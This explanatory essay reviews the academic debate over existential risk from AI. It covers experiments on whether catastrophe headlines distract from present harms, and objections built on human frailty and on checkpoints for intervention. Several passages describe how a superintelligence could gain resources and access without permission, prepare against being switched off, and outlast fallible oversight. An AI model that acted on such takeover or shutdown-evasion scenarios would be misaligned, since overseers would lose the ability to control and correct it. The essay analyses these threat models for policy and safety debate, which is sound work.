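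One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read about its immediate problems, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

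The headlines about catastrophic risks raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first study, they also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, though the evidence for this was weaker in the third.

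One result in the second study suggested distraction. People who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, which makes chance findings more likely. In the larger third study, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been due to chance.

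Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. The ten-year limit probably contributed to the second result, since someone who expects a catastrophe in thirty years would have to give it a low rating. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes described the main finding more cautiously than the study's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

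These experiments are better evidence than Swoboda and colleagues had in January 2025, but they test a different part of the dispute. The four alleged effects in the paper concern investors, executives, companies and politicians, while Hoes and Gilardi measured what members of the public believed just after reading a few headlines. Participants could also rate both risks highly, whereas a legislator who spends time on one bill has less time for others.

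*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) also tested how well different messages mobilise people. Among its 1,063 respondents, existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential. A message that moves so few people is unlikely to crowd out public concern about other issues. But campaigners who keep using it may be wasting money and airtime that could have won support for regulation, which would also be a kind of distraction.

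### The claim that speculation harms regulation

Bareis and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Swoboda's paper. They argue that speculative accounts of existential risk hinder the regulation of AI's present harms, and that policymakers should not prioritise such scenarios. Their review does not cite Swoboda's paper, though it cites an earlier article on AI governance that Uuk co-wrote. Swoboda's paper could not have been among the 81 they analysed, because they searched two academic databases on 27 September 2024, about three months before its preprint appeared.

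The search produced 233 results. After removing duplicates and irrelevant papers, the reviewers examined the assumptions about AI, time and society in the rest. They found that many authors compared machines with people, moved from discussing existing AI to discussing a vaguely defined general intelligence, or calculated probabilities for events without precedent. Almost none considered the chips, money, infrastructure and politics on which any future AI would depend.

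This is a serious criticism of the literature, but it is not evidence about regulation, because a paper can make a weak argument about superintelligence without taking up legislators' time. Bareis and colleagues rely on examples to show the political effect. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction in a 2023 speech, and Yoshua Bengio later took a role in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. These examples show that the idea has influence, but not that it drew attention away from present harms. The EU's AI Act came into force less than a year after the speech, and many of its rules concern present uses of AI such as hiring and policing.

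Bareis and colleagues are less convincing when they write that links between Vice President JD Vance and investors such as Marc Andreessen helped bring existential risk to the centre of US policymaking. They themselves describe Andreessen as an accelerationist, someone who wants AI to develop faster, and the administration in which Vance serves revoked Biden's order on its first day.

More generally, Bareis and colleagues hold that any resources spent on one possible future are inevitably taken from another future or a present problem. Swoboda and colleagues deny that attention and resources always work this way, because interest in extinction can lead people to think about AI's other risks. Both can be right in different cases, since a newspaper reader may become more worried about all of AI's risks, while a regulator with a fixed budget has to choose among them. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging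 with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes a more moderate objection, which Swoboda and colleagues' reply hardly affects. The organisation takes long-term risks seriously, but objects that superintelligence gets outsized attention when highly capable models already need urgent governance.

Whether that attention is excessive depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, criticised *Nature*'s editorial for overlooking the basic rule of risk management that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price suggested commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Even at those odds, an event that would kill all eight billion people has an expected toll of 800 deaths. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning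 researcher gave a far higher probability, a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction.

Bareis and colleagues distrust numerical estimates of extinction risk, which they think make guesswork look objective. Their caution is reasonable, since nobody can check a 5% estimate against a record of past extinctions. But people who decline to give a number still have to decide whether to act. Price points out that doing nothing is also a choice, and that people often have to manage risks using rough expert judgements.

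Price's rule still does not settle how to divide a budget. Suppose a regulator has ten inspectors and knows that a hiring system is rejecting qualified applicants today. The rule gives the regulator a reason to assign someone to catastrophic risks, but it does not determine whether that should be one inspector or five.

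## Can human reform or timely intervention remove the risk?

According to the Argument from Human Frailty, the second objection that Swoboda and colleagues examine, AI threatens humanity only through familiar human failings. Reducing those failings would lower both present harms and the risk of extinction, so regulators would not have to choose between the two. Because people already have good reasons to do this, the argument goes, separate work on superintelligence is largely unnecessary.

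### The Argument from Human Frailty

Swoboda and colleagues define human frailties as the limitations people have because of their typical attributes. Physical frailties are limits on such things as speed, perception and stamina. Mental frailties include ignorance, bias, forgetfulness and poor reasoning, and moral ones include selfishness, recklessness and weakness of will. Organisations and communities have collective frailties. All of these can affect how people design, use and regulate AI, as some simple illustrations show:

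| Frailty | In design | In use | In regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | A tired tester misses a fault | An operator reacts too slowly to a fast system | Inspectors cannot read every record |
| Mental | Engineers do not foresee where a goal will lead | A doctor trusts a program because it is usually right | Lawmakers misunderstand the technology |
| Moral | A company skips tests to release first | A criminal uses AI to plan an attack | An official favours a future employer |
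| Collective | Each team assumes another has checked for safety | Hospitals copy one another in adopting a faulty system | Parties block a rule because their rivals proposed it |

AI could cause these harms without being superintelligent. The roboticist Noel Sharkey blamed many of AI's risks on "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". Others expect a slow disaster in which AI worsens existing problems, or fear a rogue political leader with AI more than they fear power-seeking AI.

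Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning in five steps:

1. AI poses an existential risk only if human frailty is present.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. Therefore, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
4. People have reasons to reduce those frailties that have nothing to do with existential risk from AI.
5. If steps 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios such as superintelligence or an AI takeover.

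The conclusion is that there is little need to devote significant resources to those scenarios.

The authors doubt that human frailty would cause every possible catastrophe. Suppose one laboratory finds a cheaper way to train models, another makes them plan further ahead, and a third lets them operate other software. Even if each team takes proper care and each discovery is useful, a system that combines all three could be dangerous. AI systems may also do some of the research, so people would not have made every decision that led to the danger.

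A defender can answer that the laboratories should have talked to one another, and that handing research to machines without enough thought is also a human failing. Swoboda and colleagues accept that this reply has merit, but it stretches "frailty" to cover every harm that any technology could cause, which makes the first step trivially true. An investigator who blamed every air crash on human limitations would always be right, because wiser people would have built a safer aircraft, but the airline wouldn't learn what to repair.

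The broad sense of "frailty" also undermines the conclusion, because anyone who takes the argument seriously would have to fund the research it was meant to make unnecessary. Swoboda and colleagues count a failure of alignment as a frailty in design, so alignment research counts as work on human frailty. So does the study of extreme scenarios, if engineers need it to find out which of their mistakes would matter most.

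A defender might do better to use "frailty" narrowly, for failings such as haste, greed and gullibility. Step 4 is then easy to accept, because companies and governments already have ordinary reasons to reduce these failings. But step 1 becomes doubtful, since a patient and honest team could still misunderstand the goals of a system it has trained. The argument works only if a single sense of "frailty" makes both steps true.

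Even if a defender found one, the argument would still depend mostly on its fifth step. Every house fire needs oxygen, but people install smoke alarms rather than remove the air. Human frailty could likewise be necessary for a catastrophe without being the easiest thing to change. Swoboda and colleagues add that a society can work on human failings and extreme scenarios at the same time, and that anyone who thinks this would cost too much has to show it. The defender could instead argue that audits and training should be funded first because they are useful even if superintelligence never arrives. That seems sensible, but it is much weaker than the claim that little else is needed.

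People may also be unable to reduce their failings enough. Swoboda and colleagues cite researchers who think human limitations would prevent anyone from adequately monitoring an AI system with human-like general abilities. They also observe that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of modern AI, disagree so widely about its dangers that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong. A defender could reply that institutions can work around failings they cannot eliminate. Pilots still get tired, so airlines limit their hours and put two in the cockpit. But airlines learned many of their safety rules from crashes, and Swoboda and colleagues warn that humanity would probably get only one chance with a dangerous superintelligence.

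The authors suggest that humanity's poor understanding may call for more drastic steps, but the point about incurable failings applies here too, because the people who take those steps will be just as fallible. If nobody can be trusted to manage a superintelligence, that is a stronger reason not to build one than to fund more research on managing it.

### The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument

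Supporters of the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument have more confidence in people. They grant, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence may arrive and may have goals that conflict with human values, but they expect humans to have several chances to stop it. The two arguments are hard to combine, because a critic who thinks human failings are the real danger has to explain why the same failings would not undermine the interventions.

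Swoboda and colleagues quote the psychologist Steven Pinker, who imagined an evil, all-powerful computer that nobody could tamper with and advised, "don't build one". In a longer version of this argument, published in the magazine *Noema* in 2023, Blake Richards and three co-authors said that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity, chips and data centres. It would therefore have reason to preserve humanity, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. In their view, it could do without people only in a fully automated economy, which is far off and which humanity could reconsider at many points along the way.

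Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, suggested in 2016 that people would notice if a machine were trying to exterminate them and would turn it off. By 2023 he was warning that AI posed an existential risk, though he was worried about malicious use rather than superintelligence. An off switch does little to prevent malicious use if the person who controls the switch is the one doing the harm.

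From these sources, Swoboda and colleagues draw five checkpoints:

- building a superintelligence, or deciding not to;
- giving up control of the resources it needs;
- developing a fully automated economy;
- giving it access to weapons of mass destruction;
- being able to shut it down if it becomes a threat.

The argument's first two premises are that a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints, and that these five are among them. The third is that at each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or mitigate the risk. The conclusion is that people can prevent existential threats from superintelligence by making appropriate decisions.

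People can have an opportunity to do something without being able to do it. A goalkeeper has an opportunity to save every penalty but still lets most of them in. The word "humans" also obscures the difference between what a group can do together and what one member can do alone. All the fishing crews in an overfished sea could stay in port, but a crew that did so alone would lose its income without saving the fish. The final checkpoint doesn't help close the gap between opportunity and ability because it is already an ability, so listing it among the premises assumes part of what the argument is supposed to prove.

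### Once a superintelligence exists

Swoboda and colleagues distrust every checkpoint except the first, because the rest come after a superintelligence exists. They think its advantage in planning and persuasion would probably let it acquire money, resources and access that nobody had decided to grant it, and prepare for an attempt to switch it off. By then, people might also depend on it so heavily that switching it off would do serious damage.

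If this is right, the argument fails in two places. A superintelligence that can get what it needs without permission does not have to pass the checkpoints on resources, automation and weapons, so the first premise would be false. People would still reach the shutdown checkpoint, but they would probably fail to shut the system down.

Bareis and colleagues call the plausibility of AI escaping human control "highly contested", and a critic could accuse Swoboda and colleagues of assuming it. That would be only partly fair, because the argument's supporters have already granted a superintelligence, which by Bostrom's definition far surpasses people, so they cannot expect it to be easy to outwit.

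But the definition covers only the system's intelligence, not the resources it has. A chess engine stronger than any human will lose to a good club player if it starts without its queen and rooks. Richards and his co-authors were concerned with physical resources such as power stations and chip factories, and intelligence alone does not determine how quickly a system could take control of them or replace them. Swoboda and colleagues may well be right that it would find a way to do so, especially if companies had already connected it to much of the economy, but this is a further premise that their opponents have not accepted.

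The argument from dependence also has a weakness, because a superintelligence that needed people would have a reason to preserve them only while it needed them. Farmers, for example, kept far fewer horses once they had tractors to pull their ploughs. A superintelligence might also keep people alive without leaving them free, an outcome which the paper's narrow definition of existential risk excludes.

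### Deciding not to build it

Swoboda and colleagues find the earliest checkpoint more promising, because people would not yet face an opponent cleverer than themselves. To use it, people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and cooperate to stop anyone from building it.

Recognition is difficult because large models have developed abilities that their makers did not predict, and scientific breakthroughs can bring sudden improvements. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, can also produce convincing but wrong explanations. Testing the finished model before release could make up for a failure to predict an ability, but only if the ability shows up in the tests and the model does no harm before or during them. Such testing would also come too late for the checkpoint in question, since the model would already exist.

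The authors cite the response to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter as evidence that cooperation is difficult. No leading AI laboratory paused, and several later released more powerful models. The authors infer that laboratories that would not stop when profits were still limited are unlikely to act responsibly when the stakes are highest. This inference is reasonable for voluntary pauses but weaker for laws, because a company that ignored the letter faced no penalty and a company that stopped would have lost ground to its rivals. A law that bound all of them would remove that disadvantage, at least within one country.

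The letter also shows that saying "don't build one" does little to dismiss the danger. As Swoboda and his co-authors observe, a call for a pause applies the checkpoint idea in practice. To avoid building a machine that may be too dangerous, people have to look for the warning signs and persuade others to stop, and they will do neither if they regard the danger as fantasy.

Governments and companies have since made some progress. On 9 November 2026, France, Canada, four other governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call. The list of signatories in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also includes Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Developers promised to set up ways to shut down their models, including during training. But Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reported that the United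 States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), three proposals in Congress would let the US government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but that approval would come after the company had decided to build it.

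### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the same problem from the other direction. They start with a simple argument that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. They then ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to explain how humanity survives, and find four main answers:

- **Technical plateau:** the science proves too difficult, so nobody can build extremely powerful AI.
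- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** some systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Pinker's advice is a form of cultural plateau, and Schmidt's off switch is a form of oversight. Supporters of the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument have granted that superintelligence may arrive with hostile goals, so they cannot use the other two answers without changing their argument. Many critics would probably prefer a technical plateau. Cappelen and colleagues reply that millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities could threaten humanity even without superintelligence, and that a technical barrier would have to last for thousands of years.

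A ban faces three obstacles in their account. People do not agree that AI is an existential threat, its benefits are tempting, and developers are in a race whose winner gets the rewards while everybody shares the risk. The first and third closely match the needs for recognition and cooperation that Swoboda and colleagues identified. The second is a separate problem, because governments might agree about the danger and be able to coordinate, yet decide that the benefits are worth the risk. They might also find it harder to stop later, when people rely on AI at work and in private.

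Cappelen and colleagues think an accident might overcome the disagreement and give governments an obvious occasion to act together. It would have to be large enough to frighten people, clearly the fault of an AI system, and hard to blame on a feature that engineers could easily fix. Their precedent is the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the age of airships. But cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, and neither has led to a general ban on the machines responsible.

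They also expect people to put accidents down to human error. This creates a problem for the Argument from Human Frailty. If most people accepted it, they would respond to a serious accident by retraining the operators or dismissing a manager, and the accident would be less likely to lead to a ban.

Preventing an AI accident can make a later catastrophe more likely. In one example from Cappelen and colleagues, safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody bans further research because nothing terrible has happened, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing one avoids certain harm and may hardly affect the chance of a ban. They recommend preparing to use accidents and near misses to win support for restrictions.

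Cappelen and colleagues object that small risks accumulate even under oversight. Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, independently of other years, the total risk would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, over 50 years and about 63% over 1,000 years. These totals depend heavily on the yearly risk staying the same. If safety research halved it every decade, the total would never exceed about 2%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety would improve so steadily, because new AI abilities would repeatedly get ahead of existing safeguards.

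To estimate the overall danger, they multiply the chances that each of the four answers fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of success, the probability of disaster is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has a 90% chance, it is one in 10,000, and if each has a 10% chance, it is about 66%. They consider the most optimistic figures unreasonable and conclude that the danger is significant, at least 5% or so.

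These figures are illustrations, and a sceptic can get below 5% without being optimistic about every answer. Giving a technical plateau a 90% chance and each of the other answers 50% yields 1.25%. The estimates also cover more than extinction, since Cappelen and colleagues include a drastic, lasting fall in population and a loss of human autonomy. The calculation is more useful for judging an imperfect safeguard. Oversight that worked only one time in ten would still cut the probability of disaster by a tenth, so a shutdown mechanism can be worth having even if Swoboda and colleagues are right not to rely on it.
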